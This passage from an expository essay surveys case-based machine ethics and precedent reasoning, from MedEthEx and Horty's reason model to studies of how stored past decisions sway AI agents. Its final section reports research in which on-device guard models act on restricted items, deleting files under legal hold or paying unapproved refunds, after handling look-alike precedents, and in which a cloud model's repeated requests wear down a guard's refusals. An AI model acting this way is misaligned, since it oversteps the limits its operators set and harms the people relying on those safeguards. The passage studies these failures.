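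MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment that a health worker recommends and the worker has to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The developers scored each option on the duties of avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, using a scale from −2 (a severe violation) to +2. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and +2 for autonomy. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept it.

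The program learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the examples with a positive verdict and none with a negative one. The rule it found was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm at all or severely violate the duty to do good. If n, b and a are the scores that accepting the refusal receives for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy, the rule is

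$$\text{challenge} \iff a < 2 \ \text{ and } \ (n < 0 \ \text{ or } \ b = -2).$$

The program learned this rule from four training cases. The scoring allowed only eighteen distinct cases of the dilemma, and on the other fourteen the rule gave the answers ethicists agreed on.

That is a striking result from four examples, but the small number of possible cases explains much of it. A person has already made most of the judgment by deciding that a frightened patient's refusal scores 1 for autonomy instead of 2. Real patients also differ in many respects that three scores can't express. The small scale did let the developers check the rule's answer in every possible case, which was a great advantage. Nobody can do that for a lesson as broad as the clinic assistant's lesson about family members.

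GenEth, which the Andersons presented in 2014, learns from an ethicist's verdicts on cases instead of starting with a fixed list of duties. The program prompts the ethicist to enter a dilemma, name the features that matter and say which action is right, then revises its principle to fit the new verdict. If two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that separates them, use a finer scale or withdraw one of the verdicts. This process is rather like reflective equilibrium, with a computer checking for consistency.

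To test the principles GenEth produced, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four areas. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88 percent) agreed with GenEth's. The test somewhat favours the program, because the Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus, and they chose topics accordingly. It provides little evidence about harder questions, on which ethicists might disagree with one another.

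The Andersons meant such principles to guide machines as well as to advise people. In *Robot Be Good*, an article for general readers, they argue that autonomous machines will soon play a big role in people's lives and should learn to behave ethically. A robot that used a GenEth principle would still apply the same principle after making a thousand decisions, unless an ethicist added a case.

### Guarini's classifier

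The particularist Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion and trained a small network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible.

All the cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions also draw on six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives each case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as a list of eight numbers. Its 24 hidden units combine each phrase with a copy of their own previous state, which works as a short-term memory. After the last phrase, the single output unit should be at 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

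Guarini found that the network learned far better when he gave it a verdict at every step instead of only at the end. For example, "Jill kills Jack" could count as impermissible until the phrase "in self-defence" made it permissible. Some networks couldn't learn the cases at all from final verdicts alone. His later simulations used 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

After training, each case produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, which can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini found that the direction in which these points varied most separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. He had given the network no information about which cases were alike, so it formed a measure of similarity while learning to reproduce the verdicts.

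He used this space to study how people change their minds about a case. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that someone kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself within nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that pregnancy after rape is similar enough for abortion to be permissible too, even if abortion is killing and disconnecting the violinist is only letting him die. Some readers were persuaded, so they must have seen the two cases as similar while they still classified them differently.

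Guarini trained his network to treat the cases differently as well. Letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, and killing for the same reason was not. The killing case duly lies on the impermissible side of the space. But whether it is *closer* to the impermissible cases depends on how one measures distance. Straight-line distance to the centre of a cluster ignores how the cluster is spread out. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

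$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the case, μ is the centre of the cluster and S is its covariance matrix, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. A point far from the centre can still count as close if it lies along a direction where the cluster is stretched. By a suitable measure, the killing case is more similar to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classifies it as impermissible.

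This helps explain how someone could come to reconsider the case, but not whether they should. In a 2006 paper, Guarini argued that a network might classify some cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people *re*classify them. A person who wants to revise a verdict looks for two cases that differ in one feature and have opposite verdicts, and asks whether that feature justifies the difference. Someone who concludes that killing is no worse than letting die when the burden was imposed has stated a principle, though perhaps a limited one. The classifier could not consider whether a feature justified a difference, so to change its answer, someone had to change the verdicts it was trained on and retrain it.

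Guarini has in mind contributory principles, which work much like Ross's prima facie duties, and the weight of a feature can vary from case to case. His earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* treats contributory standards that are short and simple enough to survey as attempts to name the dimensions along which cases resemble one another. This puts him near the compromise between Ross and Dancy. The network is weak evidence for that position, though, because Guarini supplied the verdicts himself. If his judgements follow contributory standards, a network that learns them well will probably seem to follow such standards too.

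### When an agent writes its own cases

The programs differ in their methods, but in every one of them people controlled what went into the collection.

| Program | Who chose the cases | Who described the facts | Whose verdicts | Does it store its own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | The researchers | The researchers | None | No |
| SIROCCO | The engineers' board | People using a restricted language | The board's | No |
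| MedEthEx | The developers | The developers, as scores | Ethicists' | No |
| GenEth | An ethicist | The ethicist, in answer to prompts | The ethicist's | No |
| Guarini's classifier | Guarini | Guarini, as lists of numbers | Guarini's | No |
| The clinic's assistant | Whoever writes to the clinic | The assistant | The assistant's | Yes |

An agent that describes its own cases saves a great deal of work and can handle requests that no board has considered. But the clinic's assistant writes its record of the March request after it has decided to answer, so the record is likely to emphasise the facts it relied on. If the assistant had overlooked the mother's note, the note would be missing from the record too, and better retrieval in June could not recover it. SIROCCO's coders could also leave things out, but they worked from the board's published account of each case, so another person could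 compare their coding with that account.

The missing verdicts are harder to replace. McLaren could measure his program against what the board had cited, and the Andersons could measure theirs against ethicists' judgments. The clinic has no such standard unless someone there reviews the assistant's decisions. If the assistant always agreed with its own earlier answers, that would show only that it was consistent.

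The order of events also matters when a collection grows by itself. SIROCCO returns the same precedents for a case no matter how many users have consulted it in the meantime. But if a husband who lacks his wife's permission writes to the clinic before the daughter does, the assistant's first precedent might be a refusal, and it might then treat the daughter more strictly. Unlike GenEth, a folder of notes also does not report a contradiction when it holds opposite answers to requests with the same facts.

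A system can make some of these three changes without the others. ProEthica no longer uses hand-coded facts, but its cases and verdicts still come from the engineers' board. The clinic could divide the work similarly, with the assistant describing each request and a manager deciding which answers go into the store.

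## How a past decision limits a later one

A manager who approves an answer for the clinic's store also needs to know which later cases it will affect. Casuists left this to judgement, and SIROCCO found relevant rulings without working out what they required. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built formal models that work out whether an earlier decision requires a particular answer to a new case or leaves the answer open. The result depends on which features the two cases share and on the reason for the earlier decision.

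### From facts to factors

Most of these models descend from HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s to argue about trade secrets in American law. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon explains why such a program can't simply compare the facts of two cases. In one line of decisions, courts held that a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn were all relevantly similar to a car because all of them were dangerous, but not visibly so.

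HYPO therefore described cases by thirteen *dimensions*, which are legally relevant aspects that can favour either side to a greater or lesser degree. One was the competitive advantage that the defendant gained from the information. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO, which replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists CATO's 26 factors. For example, one favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and another favours the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures. Factors lose some detail, such as the size of an advantage, but they are easier to reason about, and most later models use them.

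HYPO generated arguments in three steps. In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, it would first support the plaintiff by citing *Space Aero v. Darling*, a similar case that the plaintiff had won. It would then respond for the defendant that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and would cite similar cases that defendants had won. Finally, it would answer these points for the plaintiff. HYPO used a collection of only 33 cases. These arguments covered what each side could say but didn't determine when a precedent leaves a court no choice.

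### Horty's reason model

Building on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, the philosopher John Horty proposed a definition of when a past decision limits a later one. In his *reason model*, a decision matters to later cases because it ranks some reasons above others. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) gives a compact version.

A case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome. The reason, U, is a set of factors that favour the outcome and that the decision-maker considered sufficient for it. Let F be the set of all the factors in the case that favoured the opposite outcome. The decision then establishes the ranking

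$$W < V \quad \text{for every } W \subseteq F \text{ and every } V \supseteq U,$$

where V contains only factors on the same side as U. In words, U outranks the opposing factors in that case, separately and together, and so does any stronger reason that includes U. A store is *consistent* if no two sets of factors outrank each other. If the store is consistent to begin with, a new decision is allowed only if the store remains consistent after adding it.

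Suppose the clinic's assistant takes requests by phone and in person. In case A, a daughter phones to ask when her father's appointment is, and her father has consented to the clinic telling her. His consent is a reason to disclose the time, but the request came by phone, which is a reason not to, because the assistant can't easily check who is calling. The assistant discloses the time because of the consent, so consent now outranks the factor "by phone".

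The assistant *follows* this precedent if it discloses for the same reason in a later case. If another relative phones with the patient's consent, and no other factor is present, the assistant has to follow it. Refusing because the request came by phone would rank "by phone" above consent and contradict case A.

In case B, a relative again phones with the patient's consent, but the appointment is at a sexual health clinic, and that sensitivity counts against disclosure. So far, consent has outweighed only the fact that the request came by phone, so the assistant may distinguish case A and refuse because of the sensitivity without contradicting any past decision. It may equally disclose because of the consent.

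Other models give a precedent more or less force. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a strict model in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, so case A would require disclosure in case B. The lesson about family members that the assistant might have derived from its March decision works the same way and would require it to answer the husband in June. Under the reason model, the assistant could refuse him without contradicting itself, even if the March record gave "she is family" as the whole reason, because his unlisted number is a factor against disclosure that was absent from the daughter's request.

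*A fortiori constraint* is weaker than the reason model. It requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for that outcome as the precedent was, meaning that it has all the factors that supported the outcome and no additional factors against it. The precedent does not need a stated reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that this is the reason model with every supporting factor included in U.

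### How the order of cases matters

In case C, a relative who has the patient's consent asks in person for the time of an appointment at the sexual health clinic. The consent favors disclosing the time, and the sensitivity of the appointment favors withholding it. If the assistant withheld the time in case B because of the sensitivity, it ranked sensitivity above consent and must withhold the time in case C too. If it disclosed the time in case B because of the consent, it ranked consent above sensitivity and must disclose the time in case C.

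A reviewer who checked only for contradictions would find none in either history, although the agent tells relatives about sensitive appointments in one and not in the other. Consistency therefore shows that an agent's decisions fit some single ranking of reasons, but not that the agent has learned the right norm.

The result also depends on which request arrives first and on how the assistant states its reason:

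| The assistant's next decision after case A | What it must do in the remaining case |
|---|---|
| Withhold in B because of sensitivity | Withhold in C |
| Withhold in B because of sensitivity and the phone together | Either |
| Disclose in B because of consent | Disclose in C |
| Withhold in C because of sensitivity | Withhold in B |
| Disclose in C because of consent | Either in B |

Suppose the clinic's manager thinks consent should outweigh either worry alone but not both together. If case C comes first, the assistant can disclose the time there and still withhold it in case B, as the manager wants. If case B comes first and the assistant records only "sensitive clinic" as its reason, it will have to refuse the relative in case C. It could have avoided this by recording both factors, but that takes some foresight. Schauer's point about judges applies here too, since whoever decides case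 B hasn't yet seen case C.

An agent's records may omit the reason for a decision. The record of the assistant's March episode includes the matching number and the mother's note, but not whether either would have been enough alone. If the record of case B also omitted the reason, only a fortiori constraint would be safe to apply. Disclosure in case B would still require disclosure in case C, which has the same consent and one fewer factor against, but a refusal in case B wouldn't constrain case C, because the phone might have been part of the reason for refusing.

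### Stores that already contain contradictions

A real store is likely to contain contradictions, and later decisions cannot remove them. The original reason model allows only decisions that leave the store consistent, so it would then forbid every decision. Canavotto studies a repair that Horty had suggested, which is to allow any decision that adds no *new* inconsistency.

Suppose that on another day the assistant refused a request just like case A because it came by phone. The two decisions now contradict each other, since one ranks consent above "by phone" and the other ranks "by phone" above consent. If a third request of the same kind arrives, the assistant may give either answer. But it must withhold the time in case B. The refusal ranked "by phone" above consent, so any stronger reason that includes "by phone" also outranks consent. Disclosing the time in case B would create a new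 contradiction by ranking consent above "by phone" and sensitivity together. Even a contradictory store can therefore settle some cases. Canavotto proves that at least one answer is always allowed and that the store never requires both.

A computer can quickly check whether a new decision contradicts the stored ones. The number of possible pairs of opposing reasons doubles with each extra factor, so twenty factors on each side give about a trillion pairs. But Canavotto shows that p + 2q comparisons are enough, where p is the number of stored cases with the opposite outcome and q the number with the same outcome. A store of 300 decisions would need at most 600 comparisons. An agent could run this check before saving each new decision, which would at least alert someone to a contradiction.

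### Norms that nobody writes in advance

Horty thinks the common law develops in much this way. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts are best thought of as producing a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and revising rules. He calls the procedure "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

Canavotto and Horty propose that machines could acquire norms in the same way. Designers who write rules by hand have to anticipate the cases, and norms that a system learns in training are hard to identify afterwards. If people decide cases as they arise and give a reason each time, they never have to write out the whole norm, and anyone can trace a ranking back to the decision that created it. At the clinic, a manager might decide one request and a nurse the next. They wouldn't need to agree on a theory of confidentiality, as long as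 each respected the rankings already in the store.

This gives early decisions a lot of influence. If the nurse happens to decide case B, the manager may inherit a ranking that she would have rejected. Horty defends precedent by appealing to social coordination. On that view, a court may have good reason to accept a ranking it dislikes, because other courts accept its rankings in turn. The defence seems weaker for an assistant that makes all the decisions itself, because it has no colleagues to coordinate with and the people its decisions affect have had no say in the ranking.

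### An agent corrected by a moral judge

In a related approach, the agent acts first and someone corrects its reasons afterwards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed such a system, and Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of it for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results.

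The agent is a simulated robot on a small grid. It has to carry a package across a bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into the river, and other people may fall in by themselves and drown. Neural networks learn how to deliver the package, how to rescue people and which moves risk pushing someone. A separate part of the program decides which obligations the robot has. It uses rules that lead from a morally relevant fact to an obligation, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", together with a ranking of the rules. At the start it has no rules. At each step, the program does the following:

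1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts from the simulation.
2. It finds the rules that apply and checks which obligations the robot can't fulfil together.
3. Where obligations conflict, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked rule. If neither rule ranks higher, it chooses at random.
4. It controls the robot accordingly. A duty to rescue hands control to the rescue network, whereas a duty not to push people only blocks dangerous moves.

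A *moral judge* then reviews the action. If the robot has violated an obligation, the judge returns the obligation φ and the fact X that was the reason for it. The program makes two changes:

$$D \leftarrow D \cup \{X \to \varphi\}, \qquad (X \to \varphi) > \delta \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S^*.$$

D is the set of rules, and S* contains the rules that the robot just acted on. The program also adds any rankings that follow from these. Suppose one person is on the bridge and another is in the water, and the robot waits to avoid pushing anyone. The judge replies that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. From then on, the rescue rule ranks above the rule against pushing.

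According to Dargasz, this guarantees that the agent's reasoning will agree with the correction whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. The guarantee doesn't cover how the robot carries out its obligations. In the tests, the judge expected the robot to keep off a bridge while someone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The robot already had the right rule, so it disregarded the judge's correction.

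The guarantee also requires the judge to be consistent. The update adds rankings and never removes any, so two opposite corrections would place each rule above the other. *Acting for the Right Reasons* notes that people may give inconsistent feedback and describes a plan to begin with automatic feedback from a hand-written theory. Dargasz's judge was also a program with fixed rules. The tests therefore show that the agent can recover a ranking someone has already written down, but not how it would handle possibly inconsistent corrections from a clinic's staff.

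After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the judge's priority for rescue. Dargasz then ran 1,000 test episodes. At least one person fell or was pushed into the water in 631 of them, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same number in which it had detected a conflict between its duties.

A comparison agent that learned from a weighted sum of rewards pushed nobody and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes where someone needed one. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The reason-based agent couldn't take this into account because its ranking put rescue first, no matter how little harm a delay would do. In another test, Dargasz placed the reason-based agent directly in the conflict 1,000 times, with random drowning and a 50 percent chance that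 a collision would push someone in. When the chance of drowning at each step rose from 10 to 30 percent, successful rescues fell from 761 to 413, while the agent still pushed about 450 people. Dargasz argues that the priority can remain sound if the judge doesn't know these probabilities. At the clinic, though, a manager would want to know how much harm a refusal or a disclosure was likely to do.

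The comparison agent was good at one particular layout. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, this agent carried out only 61 rescues in 791 episodes that required one, and it needed complete retraining. The reason-based agent also did badly at first, with 99 rescues in 396 such episodes, but it needed only a new rescue network and kept the same rules and ranking.

This agent generalizes from a correction more broadly than the reason model would. It ranks single rules, so if consent outranked both the phone and sensitivity individually, it would also outrank the two together. In the reason model, two factors that consent outweighs individually may still outweigh it in combination, which is why case B can stay open after a disclosure in case C. The agent also keeps the rule and discards the episode, so if someone later doubted a ranking, the agent's rules wouldn't show what had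 happened on the bridge when the judge made the correction.

### Who identifies the factors

These models need a list of factors to compare cases, and as with Truth-Teller and MedEthEx, whoever describes the case has already made much of the moral judgement. Case C had two factors because asking in person counted only as the absence of a phone call. Suppose the clinic's staff check visitors' identity cards, and the description of the same visit adds confirmed identity as a factor in favour of disclosure. The refusal in case B would then no longer prevent the assistant from disclosing the time in case C, because case B ranked sensitivity above consent alone, and consent and identity together would support disclosure in case C.

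An agent that describes its own cases could avoid almost any inconvenient precedent in this way without contradicting itself. People can limit this by fixing the list of factors in advance, as CATO's developers did for trade secrets. But a fixed list will leave out some features that matter, and it assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which particularists deny.

If people don't label each case by hand, a language model has to find the factors in ordinary text. Zhang and Ashley tested whether the activations of three small models, the numbers a model computes as it reads, contain information about CATO's factors. They trained simple classifiers on these activations and measured how well the classifiers ranked passages with a factor above passages without it. For every factor in every model, the best score was at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.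 A classifier that used only words and pairs of words was nearly perfect too, so the result doesn't show whether the models represent the legal idea or just its usual wording.

The passages were also easy to label. A language model wrote them, each was two to four sentences long, and each centred on one factor. A human check matched the models' labels on 217 of 220 passages, but Zhang and Ashley had already discarded any passage whose intended factor the models did not confirm. Real records are messier, and labelling them can depend on small differences in meaning. CATO has separate factors for information that someone *could* obtain by taking a product apart and information that the defendant actually obtained that way. The mother's note about transport also needs careful reading, since it probably implies consent to tell her daughter the time of the visit but not the reason for it.

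Language models have had trouble reasoning with factors even when given the correct ones. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of artificial cases with four factors each. The models were good at listing the differences that might justify distinguishing a precedent. They were 65 to 92 percent accurate at judging whether a given difference left a gap in the argument or whether other factors could make up for it. When asked to list every difference that mattered, they were only 11 to 34 percent accurate. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right, so these last figures look worse than a count of individual errors would. The models were from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

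An ordinary program that applied fixed rules produced the answer key, so a designer can avoid some of these errors by using such a program. The clinic could have a language model identify the factors and leave the ranking to conventional code. The code would not catch a mistake about the factors. If the model recorded the mother's note as general consent, the code might apply its rules correctly and still require the assistant to tell her daughter about an appointment the mother wanted to keep private.

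## Choosing which precedents apply

A program that ranks reasons can only use the precedents it receives. Someone has to choose whose decisions count as precedents, which cases are stored, and which stored case governs a new request. If the clinic leaves these choices to the software, it treats the assistant's own decisions as precedents, stores every one, and retrieves the records whose text is most similar to the new message.

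### Filling a store on purpose

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed that people should build the collection deliberately, before an AI system relies on it. They tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice. It has four stages:

1. *Collect seed cases.* The researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and shows them advertisements asks what its legal strategy should be.
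2. *Ask experts which features matter.* Twenty legal experts, in six online workshops, considered which of five kinds of response an AI system could properly give, from a refusal to a detailed answer citing specific laws. They then discussed what had influenced their choices. For the game company, they mentioned whether children play the games and whether the advertisers collect data too.
3. *Generate variants.* GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one of these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company.
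4. *Ask the public.* Paid workers rate the five responses to each case for appropriateness and harm. They also correct variants that make no sense.

The third stage partly addresses Schauer's worry that the cases that happen to arise may be atypical. The clinic's manager could generate versions of the March request in which the daughter's number doesn't match or her mother left no note, and decide them all before a relative in either situation writes. Deciding cases that differ in only one respect also shows where the answer changes.

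Feng and colleagues described a process and gave samples of its output. They did not test whether using the collection would improve a system's answers, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements.

The rating questions would also need to change for the clinic. Two of the three are about harm to the rater or to other people who ask the same question. When a relative asks about an appointment, the person most at risk is the patient, who hasn't asked anything. Raters who imagined themselves as the worried relative might approve of far too much.

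### Cases and written principles

The main alternative to a collection of cases is a list of principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow a written list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses legal theory to compare the two approaches. A model told to be fair will apply whatever "fair" came to mean in its training data, and its developers can't easily predict what that will be in a new situation. Decided cases make the word's meaning more definite. They also let people agree on an answer without agreeing on the reason for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. The New York task force on surrogacy reached such an agreement.

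Caputo doesn't think cases are enough by themselves. Sunstein, like Schauer, observes that any two cases are similar in countless ways and different in countless others, so a set of decisions doesn't determine which similarities a model will rely on in the next case. People could add examples to rule out wrong readings, but to rule out all of them they would have to decide almost every possible case in advance.

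Caputo also objects to letting experts choose the dimensions, because the variants then differ only in ways the experts already thought important, and groups not represented among the experts have no say. In Caputo's alternative, members of the public choose principles, a model generates possible applications of them, and people accept or reject each one and explain why. Cases that involve several principles go to people who chose different ones. If they still agree on an answer, that answer becomes a fixed point for later cases.

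This combination is close to soft-core casuistry, and it seems better than either method alone. The case for dropping the experts is weaker, because someone or something still has to decide which differences to vary. Under Caputo's proposal the model largely decides, and Caputo describes its training data as favouring majority views. A receptionist of twenty years may know that estranged husbands sometimes phone to find out where their wives will be. Members of the public might not think of this, and a model might not generate it. The clinic could let both patients and staff add dimensions. Caputo, who has since begun working with the *Case Repositories* team, calls for experiments to test which of these designs improves a model's behaviour.

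### What agents copy from their own records

Most agents fill their stores with their own work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how much it matters which records an agent keeps. They used three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieved similar past tasks along with the answers it had given. The researchers varied the rule for adding new records and measured the percentage of tasks that each agent got right:

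| What enters the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when they stored every result than when they added nothing to memory, and the difference was clear for two of them. The researchers attribute this to what they call *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the old answer. An agent that retrieves a mistake therefore tends to repeat it, and if it stores the result, it then has two bad examples to retrieve.

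Removing records can help too. When the researchers deleted records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results, accuracy on hospital records rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. Many of the deleted records had looked as similar to the new tasks as the ones that stayed, but had been of little use as examples. The improvement depended on judging results reliably. When a language model was the judge, the same kind of deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

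These tasks have correct answers, and the strictest rule used those answers in place of a human reviewer. The clinic has no such answers about what relatives may know, so a manager would have to do the checking. Xiong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the copying also appeared in larger models of the time.

Some systems use only cases that people have decided. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how pressure from supervisors, colleagues and memory affects an agent's safety, and uses language models to judge what the agents did. Separate judges for unauthorised disclosures, destructive operations and poor work have stores of 241, 238 and 477 examples, respectively. Each example includes the task, what the agent did, a human verdict and the reason for it. Before deciding, a judge retrieves the three examples most similar to the new episode.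 Like the rulings in SIROCCO, these are adjudicated cases, so the judge doesn't depend on its own past opinions, but it still depends on similarity to pick the right three.

### Retrieving a case and deciding whether it applies

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, make relevance a separate step. They first circulated this work in 2023, so its results for language models concern systems several generations old. The method works as follows:

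1. The system retrieves the past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case, usually fifteen of them.
2. A person or a language model marks each one either as a precedent or as not applying, because some critical difference means that the argument for the old decision doesn't carry over. This is distinguishing, done one case at a time.
3. The system derives its answer from the decisions in the cases marked as precedents.

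Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the first, people and models decided whether to keep or remove comments by the standards of three Reddit communities. In the second, they rated how toxic posts were by the standards of two groups of social media users, one that had been targeted by toxic content and one that had not. An answer counted as correct if it matched the community's or group's past decision. In four of the five groups, people who used cases were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than people who used written guidelines, and for language models the gain was 20.8 to 32.9 points. Neither people nor models did significantly better with cases in the fifth, a forum where users ask strangers to judge their personal conduct. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because the forum's moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguity.

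Accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three retrieved cases. It levelled off at about three cases for one group and five for another, but was still improving at ten for a third. A designer without the correct answers couldn't know how many cases to retrieve.

After marking the precedents, people also gave their own final answer, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where cases had helped, these final answers were not significantly better than answers based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents should be binding.

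That conclusion holds if the aim is to reproduce a community's practice. The precedents and the correct answers came from the same body of past decisions, so the precedents contained unwritten habits that the guidelines lacked. But if moderators had been unfair to some users, a person who followed the unfair precedents would have scored higher than one who refused to. So the experiment can't show that binding precedents lead to better decisions than a community has already made.

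### The pull of a recorded answer

Chen and Zhang's method checks whether old records are relevant, but many agents skip this step. They put the records into the context window and leave the model to decide how to use them. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the influence of a past case's facts from that of its recorded decision.

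In one example, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request could go either way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts. The researchers then showed the model three near-copies of the request with facts that clearly called for denial, such as guests who had left the tap running for an hour. When these cases were marked as denied, the model approved the original request in none of six attempts. When they were wrongly marked as approved, it approved the request in all six.

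Across 65 borderline requests under nine companies' and agencies' policies, changing the marks on past near-copies of the request from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. The effect also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6.3 points, which could have been chance.

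The marks influenced larger models less. Three of the six Claude and GPT models followed them, but the largest from each company, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. The facts of the past cases influenced all six. When the researchers removed the marks, the models were 13 to 41 points *less* likely to approve the new request alongside past cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. For example, ten minutes of hot water seems a minor complaint next to that of a guest who had no water at all. The models may have detected what the new request lacked, or the strong cases may have raised their standard for approval. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

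Past cases can reduce a model's agreement with human annotators even when the recorded decisions are correct. When a keyword search supplied such cases, Opus agreed with the annotators 19.7 percentage points less often than it did without past cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. The researchers had chosen requests that DeepSeek found difficult, and the policies seldom settled them directly, so some of these disagreements may be reasonable. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a store of correct decisions will improve a capable model's judgement.

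### When a correct decision leads to a violation

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, found a related failure in agents that had made no mistakes. They studied what they call guards, small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In each test, the guard works through a queue of ten items and can act on each one, skip it or ask the user. Depending on the test, acting means deleting an old file, approving a refund or removing an unused software package.

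The seventh item is always restricted. In the file test, for instance, it is under a legal hold, which forbids deletion. The researchers ran each queue in two versions that differed only in the third item. In one version this was an ordinary file. In the other it was a *look-alike*, a file with the same kind of legal-hold marking, but whose hold the legal department had lifted. Deleting the look-alike is correct, and deleting the seventh file is wrong in both versions. If V means that the guard acts on the restricted item, the effect of the precedent is

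$$\Delta = \Pr(V \mid \text{third item is a look-alike}) - \Pr(V \mid \text{third item is ordinary}).$$

A guard that judged each item by its own status would have a Δ of zero. All 13 open-weight models tested, from nine developers, had a positive Δ. The share of runs without a violation fell most in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, from 94.5 to 47.1 percent. Qwen3.5-9B acted on the restricted item once in 192 runs after an ordinary item and 45 times after a look-alike, so a developer who tested it without look-alikes would have thought it almost perfectly safe. The effect was tiny in a few models, such as Seed-OSS-36B, which went from no violations to 4 in 1,536 runs.

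A refusal also gives limited protection if the cloud model can ask again. If a guard wrongly releases an item with probability p each time, the chance of at least one release in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5 percent, that chance first exceeds 50 percent at the fourteenth attempt. The researchers measured the risk by sending the same request ten times, each in a new session. The look-alike raised Nemotron's chance of releasing the item at least once from 18 to 75 percent.

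#### Editing the agent's history

To find out why this happened, Tian and colleagues rewrote parts of the guard's history and had it decide about the restricted item again. In runs where the guard had acted on the look-alike, they changed that action to a skip, which made the guard more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same change to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. In the seven models they tested together, changing the action to a question for the user also made the guard more likely to ask about the restricted item. The guards were repeating the action recorded for the look-alike, even when the edited action was needlessly cautious.

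One look-alike was enough, and three more added little. Similarity to the restricted item mattered more than the number of look-alikes. In the refund test, the restricted item was a $2,400 refund without the required manager's approval. Qwen3.5-4B paid it in 13.5 percent of runs after handling a properly approved $210 refund, and in 56 percent after handling an approved $2,150 refund, although the size of the earlier refund has no bearing on whether a manager approved the later one.

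#### Why stating the status helps

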